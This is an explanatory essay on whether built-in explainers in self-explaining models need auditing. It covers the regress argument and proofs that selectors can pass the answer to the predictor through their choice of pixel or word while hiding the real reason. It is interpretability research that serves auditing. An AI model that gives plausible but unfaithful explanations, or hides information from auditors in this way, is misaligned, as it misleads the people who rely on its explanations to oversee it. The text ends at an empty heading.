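# Is a Built-In Explainer Just Another Black Box? The Regress Argument Against Jointly Trained Explanation Modules

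## Models that explain their own predictions

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning system that outputs a reason along with each prediction. For example, a network that reads knee X-rays might grade the severity of arthritis and list findings such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The model has a predictor, which outputs the answer, and an explanation module, or explainer, which outputs what the user receives as the reason for it. Developers commonly use joint training, which means fitting both parts together on the same data and against one combined objective.

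Models that explain their own predictions are meant to help with a general problem: someone who has all of a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, can rerun every step of its arithmetic and still not know why it graded a particular X-ray as severe. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Only the first kind matters here, because publishing the weights would end the secrecy without making the function easier to comprehend. In what is known as the regress argument, critics reply that a built-in explainer is itself a learned function that nobody has verified, so its output needs checking as much as the predictor's does, and a learned checker would need checking too.

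### Explaining from outside and building the explanation in

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, divide existing work on explanation into two camps, post-hoc and intrinsic. In the post-hoc camp, developers train a model without planning for explanation, and someone then applies a separate method to explain it. A common method estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and colours the image accordingly. In the intrinsic camp, developers constrain the architecture so that the explanation is part of the model. The classic example is a decision tree, where the path from root to leaf is both the computation and the explanation. Post-hoc researchers believe that people can explain black-box models, though with difficulty, and that unconstrained models will serve more purposes. Intrinsic researchers believe that people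 can explain only models designed for explanation, and that this design need not reduce accuracy.

They differ mostly on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, gives an example from CT scans of the spine. A radiologist finds the L1 vertebra by scanning down the body to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one below. The networks that Elton and coworkers trained for this task were brittle, so Elton thought they probably relied on some other cue, perhaps "the bright object just above the kidneys". Suppose a network that relied on this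 kidney cue printed the radiologist's rule beside its answer. Any radiologist would accept the explanation, and the label would be right on most scans. But the explanation would misdescribe how the network found L1, and a user who believed it would trust the network even on scans where the kidney cue fails.

Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be fully faithful to the model it explains. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even where an explanation matches the model's predictions, it can misstate how the model made them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so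 an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions quite well. In Rudin's view, an interpretable model avoids these problems because its explanation is the computation it performs.

This expectation then spread to deep networks. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 200 papers on networks with built-in explanations, and describes the aim as explanations that are inherent, transparent and faithful. The category includes networks that produce a written rationale through an explanation generator. Rudin's argument does not obviously extend to these networks. It concerns models whose form is constrained enough for a person to follow, such as a three-rule list for predicting re-arrest, and adding an output to a deep network does not make it such a model. Madsen and colleagues classify jointly trained explainers and self-explaining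 text models separately from intrinsic methods. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified with the same tests that apply to after-the-fact methods. They give the example of attention weights (scores that set how much each word counts in a network), which researchers took for built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

### Ways to wire an explainer

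The value of a built-in explanation depends first on where it sits in the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested several designs on the same knee X-ray task. Radiologists had given each of the 36,369 examples a severity grade from 0 to 3 and scores for ten clinical findings, or concepts, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs.

The loosest arrangement is a side branch. The early layers turn pixels into general features, then the network splits into one branch that outputs the grade and another that outputs the ten findings. Koh and colleagues found that this version graded slightly better than a network trained without the findings, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.425 against 0.441. But editing the bone-spur score doesn't change the grade, because the two branches share only the early layers and the findings don't feed into the grade.

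Elton raises this objection to two lung-cancer networks. Both output visual attributes of a nodule as the explanation for a diagnosis, but neither comes with evidence that the attributes are related to the diagnosis. The wiring of these networks is more mixed than Elton's objection suggests. In *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2018) feed the diagnosis branch the shared features plus a hidden layer from each of five attribute branches. The attribute branches can therefore influence the diagnosis, though the attribute labels that the radiologist reads are not themselves inputs to it. Shen and colleagues show one nodule that the network correctly classed as benign while getting four of the five attributes wrong, and another for which it got all five attributes right but the diagnosis wrong. Neither case proves that the explanations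 are unfaithful, since a network can rely on a mistaken finding, but they do show that a radiologist cannot take a correct list of attributes as a sign that the diagnosis is sound.

A stricter design computes the prediction from the explanation. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts ten concept scores from the X-ray, and a small second network computes the grade from those scores alone. On the knee task this did not reduce accuracy (the error was 0.418 with joint training). Editing the scores does change the grade in this design. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the predicted scores with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) presents the other network that Elton criticises. As described there, it also follows this design,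 because its diagnosis depends only on the part of the network that represents six attributes. However, each attribute is represented by a vector of sixteen numbers whose length stands for the attribute's score, and the diagnosis layer receives all sixteen numbers rather than just the length.

A selector also limits what the predictor sees, but it needs no list of findings. One network takes the X-ray and outputs a mask that marks which pixels to keep and which to hide. A placeholder value replaces the hidden pixels, and a second network grades what is left. The user sees the remaining patch, say the inner edge of the joint, as the explanation. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) analyse this design, test it on chest X-rays and other data, and show that the choice of pixels can itself carry the answer. In *SMILE*, a recent variant, Yang, Schmatz and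 colleagues (2026) train a diagnostic system on several kinds of medical data at once, and have it pick out the most informative elements of each kind while it learns to diagnose.

Other models put weights on concepts. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) observe that people can read a linear formula, in which each factor has a fixed weight and the contributions add up. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) keeps the sum but uses a deep network to compute new weights for every input. For a knee X-ray, the explanation would be a short list of concepts, showing how strongly each is present and how much weight it has in the grade. Ideally, experts supply the concepts; the paper gives the example of the ruggedness, irregularity and elongation of tissue, which doctors look for in tumours. Without such a list, the network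 learns its own concepts, and the user has to guess what each one means from the training images that score highest on it.

That guess may be hard to make. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN on the knee task, then fitted a simple linear readout to recover the radiologists' ten findings from it. The readout's average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, so in this case the self-explaining design had not brought the network's concepts any closer to the radiologists' findings. The error for the bottleneck models was about 0.53.

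Finally, the network can write its reason in words, such as "severe, with marked narrowing of the joint space and bone spurs at the margin". *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks* (Spinks and Moens, 2019) describes such a system for hospital X-rays. The system forms an internal text representation of the image and decodes that representation into both a diagnosis and a written justification. In a study of clinical experts' opinions, the justifications did significantly better than heat maps, but this is evidence only that they are plausible. As in a side branch, both outputs come from a common source, and the diagnosis does not have to pass through the sentence that the clinician reads.

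### What joint training optimises

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, and the procedure adjusts all the weights to bring that number down. For a jointly trained explainer the loss has the general form

total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × (explanation term 1) + λ₂ × (explanation term 2) + …

Developers choose the value of each λ, which sets how much predictive accuracy can be lost in training in exchange for an improvement in the matching explanation term. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) shows that several popular selector methods are special cases of one such objective. The other designs differ mainly in the terms they add.

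| Wiring | Objective described by | Explanation terms | What makes the terms small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side branch with links to the diagnosis | Shen and colleagues | One loss per attribute | Agreement with radiologists' attribute labels |
| Concept layer | Koh and colleagues | One loss per concept | Agreement with radiologists' concept scores |
| Selector | Jethani and colleagues | Penalty on the size of the selection | Keeping fewer pixels |
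| Weights on concepts | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Stability; reconstruction | Weights that match the model's behaviour near the input; concepts that retain enough to rebuild it |
| Generated text | Jacovi and Goldberg | Loss on the wording | Similarity to explanations that people wrote |

The choice of λ affects the explanation. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main joint model on the knee task. When they lowered it to 0.01, so that predicting the grade dominated training, the concept scores matched the findings they were named after less closely. Replacing those scores with the radiologists' true values made the grades slightly worse, because the predictor had learned to use the scores as something other than measures of the named findings.

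The prediction loss favours accuracy, the selection penalty favours brevity, and the attribute, concept and text losses favour explanations that resemble what a human expert would have given. In the chest X-ray system of *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), for example, the training data include a "ground-truth causal explanation" for each image. This is a list of anomalies, each marked present, absent or uncertain. The list describes the patient, so it would be the same however the network reached its prediction.

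No term in the table measures faithfulness directly. The SENN stability term comes closest, since it penalises a gap between the displayed weights and how the output actually changes around the image, but it does not check what the concepts stand for. The selector's prediction loss is also meant as a proxy, on the assumption that pixels sufficient to predict the answer must be the important ones. But the predictor that tests whether the kept pixels are sufficient was trained alongside the selector and has adapted to it. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why nobody simply adds a faithfulness term. It would need explanations labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and people cannot supply those labels, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. For text, Madsen and colleagues conclude that models trained on human-written explanations learn to produce very convincing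 explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

If training does not ensure that explanations are faithful, someone has to check afterwards. Auditing a model means testing whether it does what its users rely on it to do, without taking its outputs on trust. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) discuss auditing predictions for fairness or for a regulator, and observe that in such work an accurate description of what the model has learned can matter more than accurate predictions. An auditor who gets that description from the built-in explainer is relying on a second learned function. Rudin complained that after-the-fact explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one, and joint training does not by itself fix that.

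## The regress argument, premise by premise

The regress argument against built-in explainers has four premises:

1. The explainer is a high-capacity learned function. It has enough adjustable weights to represent an enormous range of rules, and training settled on one of them.
2. Training can succeed, in the sense of reaching a low loss, without making the explanations faithful.
3. People should not trust a learned function of this kind without an audit.
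4. If the auditor is another learned explainer, premises 1 to 3 apply to it too.

Premise 1 is true of most self-explaining networks, including some that look simple. Madsen and colleagues point out that developers often constrain one part of a network and leave ordinary opaque layers elsewhere. In early attention models for text, the attention step is an easy-to-follow weighted sum. But the items in the sum come from a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and mixes information from different words. A large weight at the fourth position therefore doesn't show that the fourth word mattered. The argument does not apply to a short decision tree, because Premise 1 is false of it.

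None of the usual training objectives has a term for faithfulness, which supports premise 2, and Jethani and colleagues prove a version of the premise for selectors. The premise is about what training allows, which may differ from what it usually produces. A jointly trained explainer may well be faithful, but a low loss is not evidence that it is.

Premise 3 is a judgement about risk, and it is easier to accept for a cancer diagnosis than for a film recommendation. One objection is that people accept each other's explanations although nobody can inspect another person's brain. Elton thinks such trust requires the listener to believe that the speaker isn't being deceptive and that the explanation matches the process that led to the decision. Years of follow-up questions and shared cases can support both beliefs about a colleague. A newly trained explainer has no such record, and building one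 would be a form of audit.

### Early versions of the argument

Elton's main example is the pair of lung-cancer networks. Clinicians had rated each nodule in the training data from 1 to 5 on visual attributes such as margin sharpness and spikiness. The developers took the predicted attributes to explain the diagnosis because the branches that output the attributes and the diagnosis join near the base of the network.

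Elton replies that a shared base is weak evidence that the diagnosis and the attributes are related. Suppose the last shared layer outputs 100 numbers. The diagnosis branch could rely on 60 of them and the attribute branches on the other 40, so both outputs could be accurate but have little connection. Adding connections between the branches would not show that the diagnosis uses the attributes, because trained networks often contain connections that do nothing, which is why engineers can compress them so heavily. Even if the diagnosis did use the attributes, a doctor would not know how much each one counted or what else the network had used. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a nodule's location in the body is strongly associated with cancer, yet their network does not include it among the attributes. Elton concludes that developers must rigorously demonstrate the link before anyone trusts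 the explanation, and proposes a statistical measure of how closely the two outputs are related.

Madsen and colleagues write that a jointly trained explainer that encodes the prediction "becomes part of the black-box problem rather than the solution". They apply similar reasoning to models that write out their own explanations, including chatbots. They consider this approach potentially "quite dangerous", because a black box produces the explanation, and they call for solid evidence of faithfulness before anyone relies on it. They grant that it has one advantage over an outside explainer. Because the same weights produce the prediction and the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on everything that led to the prediction. But in 2024 they knew of no method that made such explanations faithful.

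The fullest statement of the argument comes from a philosophy paper, Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine an opaque algorithm A that classifies skin cancers, and an interpreting algorithm P that describes A in terms of the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor sees P's output, an appealing heat map or decision tree, and comes to believe that it represents what happens inside A. But the doctor has no grounds for this belief, because P may be as opaque as A and might, for instance, leave out variables that matter. To justify the belief, someone would have to show that P is transparent, so the original problem has moved from A to P. Their P is a separate program, but the reasoning applies equally to a module inside A.

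Durán and Jongsma conflate whether a person can follow P with whether P correctly describes A, and an auditor needs to keep these questions separate. If P were a list of three rules about moles, any doctor could follow it, and the charge that P is itself opaque would fail. The doctor would still need to test A for evidence that it works by those rules, but would not need another explainer to interpret P.

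### How it differs from Rudin's argument

Rudin's argument that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to a second model that imitates the first. A built-in explainer need not imitate anything. In a concept bottleneck model, the network uses the ten clinical findings to compute the grade, so the findings could be faithful on every X-ray without duplicating the whole network. Rudin's argument therefore doesn't show that built-in explanations are wrong. The regress argument has a weaker conclusion, that nobody has yet given a reason to believe they are right.

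Rudin's step from "incomplete" to "wrong" is questionable even for after-the-fact explanations. The claim "Without the bone spur, the network would have given a lower grade" can be true of a particular X-ray without describing the rest of the network. Rudin separately objects to explanations that leave out too much. In one example, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as a map of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Both maps may correctly mark the pixels the network uses, but neither shows how it uses them.

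The two arguments also lead to different advice. Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to read. One such model, a three-rule list based on age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that needs more than 130 inputs. People can check the list by reading it, so they don't need a chain of explainers. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 reply to Rudin, disputes that the regress stops there, arguing that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even decision trees need explaining. If that is right, reading a model is sometimes not enough. But the reply belongs to a line of work that explains models by formal logic, and adding a logical derivation would not restart the regress because a derivation is not a learned function.

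### Three conclusions that need different premises

The mildest conclusion is that the explainer needs some audit. This follows from premises 1 to 3, which are that the explainer is a learned function, that its training doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and that people should not trust such functions unaudited. Premise 4 isn't needed. Elton argues only for this conclusion, as do Madsen and colleagues.

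The four premises do not establish the stronger conclusion that the explainer needs the same audit as the model. That would follow only if the predictor and the explainer had to meet the same standard, and they don't. To audit the predictor in the knee X-ray system, someone compares its grades with radiologists' grades on new images. Comparing the explainer's findings with radiologists' findings would show whether they are correct about the patient's knee, but not whether the network used them to reach the grade. That requires a different test, such as changing the bone-spur score and seeing whether the grade changes.

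The strongest conclusion, that no audit can ever finish, requires all four premises and an assumption that critics often leave unstated, that every available auditor is a learned explainer. Premise 4 is conditional, so it creates an endless chain only if that assumption holds. Someone who edits a concept score, reads a rule list or checks a formal proof is not using a learned explainer, and one adequate check of this kind would end the chain. A critic could reply that human experts are learned functions too, but would need a new argument for premise 2, because nobody trained the radiologist and the network together to minimise a shared loss.

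### When a regress is vicious

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. Some regresses are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, for example, and few people consider this a problem for arithmetic. A regress is vicious when it conflicts with something else that people have reason to believe, or when it prevents a theory from doing what it is meant to do. For example, the claim that every event was caused by an earlier one leads to a regress that conflicts with evidence that time began a finite number of years ago.

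The encyclopedia illustrates the second kind of failure with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who is now one bag short. If the chain never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody is short of one. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, writing about things that depend on other things for their existence, thinks that such a chain still explains how each member came to have what it has, though not why anything in the chain has it at all. Whether the regress is vicious then depends on which of these we wanted to explain.

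For a hospital that wants to rely on an explainer, the unanswered question is the important one. Call the explainer E₁, the learned auditor that checks it E₂, and so on. If every auditor needs another, the rule is

Eₙ is trustworthy only if Eₙ₊₁ is trustworthy, for every n.

The rule holds whether every member of the chain is trustworthy or none is. Lengthening the chain never shows which, so the regress is vicious as a way of establishing trust.

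That result depends on requiring each auditor to be fully vindicated before its verdict counts for anything. Suppose instead an audit catches an unfaithful explainer nine times out of ten. If the errors of three such audits were independent, all three would miss it only once in a thousand cases, and the hospital could reasonably stop there. Independence is a strong assumption for learned auditors, however, because networks trained on similar data with similar objectives may share a blind spot. Someone would also still have to establish that the catch rate is nine in ten.

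Philosophers recognise three ways to deal with a chain of justification. Foundationalists hold that the chain ends in something that doesn't depend on a further member for support. Coherentists let the members support one another, in a circle or a web. Infinitists accept that the chain has no end. Few philosophers are infinitists, and the view doesn't help an auditor, who has to finish by a deadline. A readable rule list or a direct experiment on the network would be a foundation, and agreement among several explainers would be a form of coherence.

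### Trusting a thermometer

A nurse can rely on a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, as long as someone has calibrated it, for example by checking that it reads 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in water boiling at sea-level pressure. We could come to trust an auditor in the same way. Premise 4 would still be true of a learned auditor, since it would be opaque and need checking. But the check could be a calibration, which requires no further explainer, so the chain would stop after one step.

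Durán and Jongsma recommend a similar approach for medical AI, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's results because the algorithm is reliable. The evidence of its reliability comes from outside the algorithm, so nobody has to see how it works. They add that a reliable result does not by itself justify a treatment.

An equivalent of melting ice is hard to find for explanations. A biopsy can show whether the nodule was cancerous, but there is usually no comparable check on an explanation because, as Madsen and colleagues put it, people can't know what a true explanation looks like. So reliabilism supports the diagnosis better than the explanation printed beside it. Researchers can construct a task in which they know which inputs determine the correct answer, but a network may get that answer some other way. A proper reference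 case would be a model whose workings they already know, perhaps because they wrote it by hand.

Calibration also has to hold for new cases. A thermometer's response changes smoothly with temperature, so checking it at a few fixed points is enough to trust the readings between them. Madsen and colleagues warn that even an explainer trained separately from its predictor may give unfaithful explanations for inputs unlike its training data. Elton thinks that deep networks can interpolate between training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them, and wants systems to warn the user when an input falls outside that range, which would at least mark the limits of the calibration.

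Joint training adds a problem that ordinary thermometers don't have. Suppose a thermometer controls the temperature of the bath used to calibrate it, and the target is 37°C. It will read 37°C even if it is faulty, because the bath will be warmed or cooled until it does. A predictor trained with its explainer similarly adjusts to whatever the explainer produces, so good predictions from the explanations are weak evidence that they are faithful.

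### Applying an explainer to its own output

La Malfa, Vadillo and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Explainability*, turn the regress into a test. They draw on the "why regress" from the philosophy of science, the idea that anyone who receives an explanation can go on to ask why that holds, and may learn something each time. In their procedure, an explainer picks out part of an image, a program hides the rest, and the explainer then works on what is left. In symbols,

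xₖ = ε(xₖ₋₁; f), starting from the original input x₀,

where f is the model and ε is the explainer. The process stops when it reaches a fixed point, an input that the explainer returns unchanged.

An explainer that can only remove pixels must eventually stop, because the image has a finite number of them, so stopping alone shows little. La Malfa and colleagues therefore also check at every step whether a chosen property holds, such as whether the model still gives the correct class. If the property holds at every step up to and including the fixed point, they call the result a certificate.

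They tried this on an image classifier with three after-the-fact explainers. The table gives their results for 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits. Self-consistency here means that the model's original classification did not change after the repeated explanation.

| Explainer | How it works | Average pixels left at the fixed point | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple model to behaviour near the input | 20 | 15% |
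| SHAP | Divides credit for the output among the pixels | 133 | 30% |
| LRP | Passes the output score back through the layers | 1,014 | 97% |

The explainer that removed about ten pixels scored highest. An explainer that always returned the entire image would score 100% without explaining anything, so a self-consistency rate means little unless the size of the explanation is also reported.

La Malfa and colleagues found a larger gap between stability and accuracy with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers then try to interpret. When the researchers applied the autoencoder repeatedly to activity inside the language model Llama-3.3-70B, it always reached a fixed point. But when they put the autoencoder's output back into the model, the share of numerical questions answered correctly fell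 from 64% to 42% after one pass, 31% after two and zero at the fixed point. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 97% to 93%. Even there, the features at the fixed point overlapped by just 0.2% with those from the first pass, so the stable explanation was almost entirely different from the original.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a certified fixed point is faithful "up to the limit of the explainer", because the model kept the property without the discarded features. This shows that the remaining features are enough for the model to give its answer, but not that the model relied on them when it had the full input. Suppose a selector keeps one pixel in the top-left corner of every severe knee X-ray and one in the top-right corner of every mild one, and its predictor has learned to read the grade from the pixel's position. Suppose also that the selector keeps the same pixel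 when it is the only one visible. The explanation then reaches a fixed point in one step and the predictor still gives the correct grade, although neither pixel shows any part of the joint.

For jointly trained explainers, the best evidence comes from self-explainable graph networks (SE-GNNs). These take in a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, score the edges by importance, and classify the graph from the weighted result. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such networks explain their own explanations. In all four representative designs they examined, some edges lost or gained importance on the second pass. The direct cause is that the network scores each edge using information from its neighbours, and the first explanation has changed how much those neighbours count. Where the researchers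 knew which edges mattered, those edges mostly kept their scores, and the changes fell on some of the unimportant ones.

The same group had argued earlier that if an explanation keeps the evidence behind a decision, the network should reproduce it on a second pass. If this is right, a changed explanation is a reason to doubt faithfulness, but an unchanged one still doesn't establish it, as the corner-pixel example shows. The stability of the important edges also depends on training. When Tai and colleagues made the penalty on explanation size very strong, the scores of important edges became sensitive to their surroundings too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

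Tai and colleagues then used the instability to clean up explanations. They lowered each edge's score in proportion to how much it had changed between passes, which added only 4–6% to the computation. Across four designs and four datasets, this improved agreement with the known important edges in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points. But agreement with the known edges measures what the network should have used, and Tai and colleagues class it as plausibility. On a separate measure of faithfulness, where lower is better, the results were mixed. One design improved from 2.07% to 1.12% on molecules labelled for benzene rings, while another worsened from 0.37% to 1.22% on molecules labelled for whether they cause mutations. Tai and colleagues suspect that the adjusted explanations differ too much from those the predictor was trained on. If so, part of the change reflects that mismatch.

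## How an explanation can carry the answer without the reason

Premise 2 of the regress argument is that training can reach a low loss without making the explanations faithful. Researchers have proved versions of this for selectors and for graph networks. The proofs work because an explainer receives the whole input, so it can compute the answer itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of what to show.

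### A rationale of one word

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a simple case from text classification. The selector keeps words instead of pixels, and the words it keeps are called the rationale. Suppose there are two classes, and the full text always determines the correct one. The selector keeps only the first word of a text in class 0 and the last word of a text in class 1.

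One negative beer review in their data begins "really cloudy, lots of sediment". If negative reviews are class 0, the rationale for this one is "really". The predictor can determine the class from the word's position alone, as with the corner pixels in the knee X-ray example, but a reader can't learn from "really" what was wrong with the beer.

Yu and colleagues use the term "degeneration" for cases where the rationale encodes the label in something trivial, such as position or punctuation, and leaves out the words that account for the label. For example, a selector could keep a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one.

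The one-word rationale meets the two requirements that developers usually set. It is sufficient, because the label is as predictable from the rationale as from the full text, and it is compact, because it could hardly be shorter. Yu and colleagues add a third requirement, comprehensiveness, which concerns the words that the selector leaves out:

H(label | words left out) ≥ H(label | words kept) + h

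Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label remains, and h is a margin that developers choose. The one-word rationale fails this test because it leaves out nearly the whole review, and anyone who read the rest could still tell that the reviewer disliked the beer.

The code works only if the selector can predict the label accurately. Yu and colleagues make this easier by giving the selector the label that a separate classifier predicts from the full text, a change meant to raise accuracy. They acknowledge that this makes degeneration worse unless something else prevents it, because the selector then only needs to encode the label it has received.

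### Counting the bits in a mask

Jethani and colleagues prove that a code of this kind can be the best available solution to the training problem. Joint training of a selector and a predictor maximises

average log-probability of the correct label − λ × R(mask)

where R is a penalty on the number of features that the selector keeps. A feature is a single input, such as one pixel. Their Lemma 1 has four conditions:

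- The input fully determines the label.
- There are no more classes than features.
- The penalty rises with every extra feature.
- The placeholder for a hidden feature never occurs as a real value, so the predictor can always tell which features the selector kept.

Under these conditions, a selector at the optimum keeps at most one feature.

The proof works by counting masks. The predictor needs log₂ K bits to tell K classes apart. With D features, there are D masks that keep exactly one feature, so if K is no larger than D, each class can have its own feature. The selector computes the class from the full input and keeps that class's feature, and the predictor looks up the class from the feature's position. The predictions are then perfect, so keeping more features would only increase the penalty.

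Images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The choice of one pixel from 784 can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The capacity grows quickly if the selector may keep more pixels:

| Pixels kept | Possible masks | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 785 | 9.6 |
| At most 2 | 307,721 | 18.2 |
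| At most 3 | 80,315,705 | 26.3 |

This capacity doesn't depend on how bright the pixels are, so the selector could keep a black pixel from the background. Suppose a person would need to see 40 pixels to recognise a 7. At λ per pixel, the penalty is 40λ for a selector that shows all 40 and λ for one that uses the code. Developers add the penalty to keep explanations short enough to read, but here it also makes the code score better than a genuine explanation.

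Lemma 1 limits only the number of features a selector keeps, so the one it keeps may still be relevant. If a single feature determined the label, a selector could show that feature and stay within the limit. But no single pixel's brightness can identify a handwritten digit, so a selector that keeps one pixel and still supports accurate predictions must be encoding the label in its choice of pixel.

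Labels in real data are rarely certain, and Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain labels in their Lemma 3. Each mask stands for a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. For a diagnosis with two outcomes, the 785 masks in the first row of the table could encode the probability of disease in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. Lemma 3 shows that such a code exists but doesn't show that it is optimal.

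Jethani and colleagues also warn that a network can encode the answer in explanations other than masks. If it learns to output the weights of a linear formula for each input, it could encode the answer in those weights. A SENN produces its explanations in much the same way.

### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

A selector can show relevant inputs and still hide part of the reason. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin measures heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging best shows how ill the patient is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

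Troponin is a control-flow feature here because it determines which other inputs matter. A jointly trained selector can pick the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the chest X-ray when it is normal, without including the troponin result. The predictor loses no information, because the type of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal. A doctor who reads the explanation sees a relevant image but not the test result that made it relevant.

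Lemma 2 covers tasks with the structure of a decision tree. The features at the branches determine which leaf applies, and each leaf predicts the label from its own set of features. The proof compares two selectors. One shows every feature on the path through the tree, and the other shows only the features used at the leaf:

whole path: best log-probability − λ × R(branch and leaf features)

leaf only: best log-probability − λ × R(leaf features)

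Both selectors allow the best possible predictions, because each leaf has a different set of features and the predictor can identify the leaf from the set it receives. The selector that leaves out the control-flow features scores higher because its penalty is smaller.

The proof depends on the leaves having different sets of features. If doctors used the same scan after either troponin result but interpreted it differently in each case, the choice of scan would no longer reveal the result. The selector would then have to show troponin or use some other code.

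### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of an explainer that computes from a patient's full record whether bacterial pneumonia or a cold is more likely. If pneumonia is more likely, it shows the patient's height, and otherwise it shows their hair colour. Neither is a sign of pneumonia, but anyone who knows this rule can diagnose the patient from the explanation as accurately as from the full record.

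Puli and colleagues use this example to motivate a definition that also covers the single pixel and the missing troponin result. They divide an explanation into the selection v, which is the set of inputs it shows, and the values a of those inputs. Let y be the answer, and let E_v equal 1 when the explainer selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. An explanation method is encoding if, with a probability above zero, it produces a selection v and values a for which

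y and E_v are dependent, given that the inputs in v have the values a.

If an explanation is encoding, someone who already knew the values of the selected inputs would learn more about the answer on hearing that the explainer had selected them. The explainer's selection of height is strong evidence of pneumonia, even though a patient's height of 180 cm is not. If an explanation is not encoding, its values alone support the same prediction as the whole explanation does. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

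They also give an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, each of which lands on 0 or 1. The label matches a 90% of the time when c = 1, and b 90% of the time when c = 0. The explainer shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, so it never shows c.

Suppose we know only that a = 1. Half the time c is 1, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time the label follows b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. The overall probability is

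0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If we also learn that the explainer selected a, we can infer that c = 1, and the probability rises to 0.9.

| What we know | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the explainer selected a | 0.9 |
| a = 1, and the explainer selected b | 0.5 |

The explanation "a = 1" therefore accompanies a prediction made with 90% confidence, although the value of a supports only 70%. The other 20 percentage points come from c, which the user never sees.

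The problem is easier to see in a version of the task without noise, where the label always matches the relevant coin. When a = 0 and b = 1, the explanation and the label both depend on c. If c = 0, the explanation is "b = 1" and the label is 1. If c = 1, the explanation is "a = 0" and the label is 0. Neither explanation mentions c, so neither accounts for the difference.

The coin explanation is encoding but not degenerate, because the coin it shows affects the label. It also meets all three of Yu and colleagues' requirements. It is compact, and it predicts the label as well as all three coins together. Puli and colleagues show that the two coins left out contain no information about the label. The label's entropy is one bit given those two coins and about 0.47 bits given the explanation, so the comprehensiveness requirement holds for any margin up to about 0.53 bits. A check on what the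 selector left out would detect the one-word rationale but not the hidden coin.

An explainer that showed c along with the relevant coin would not be encoding, since the user could see why that coin mattered. But an explanation can avoid encoding and still be useless. An explainer that showed hair colour for every patient would not be encoding either, because a choice that never varies carries no information.

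*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring the probability of a selection to depend only on the values of the selected features. If two inputs agree on those features, the selector must be equally likely to make that selection for both. The coin explainer fails because changing the hidden coin c changes the selection. An explainer whose choice depended on a hidden input unrelated to the label would also fail, although Puli and colleagues would not count that as encoding.

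Puli and colleagues allow y to be either the true label in the data or the output of a model. An auditor who wants to know how a model reached its predictions should use the model's output as y.

### Green and violet nodes

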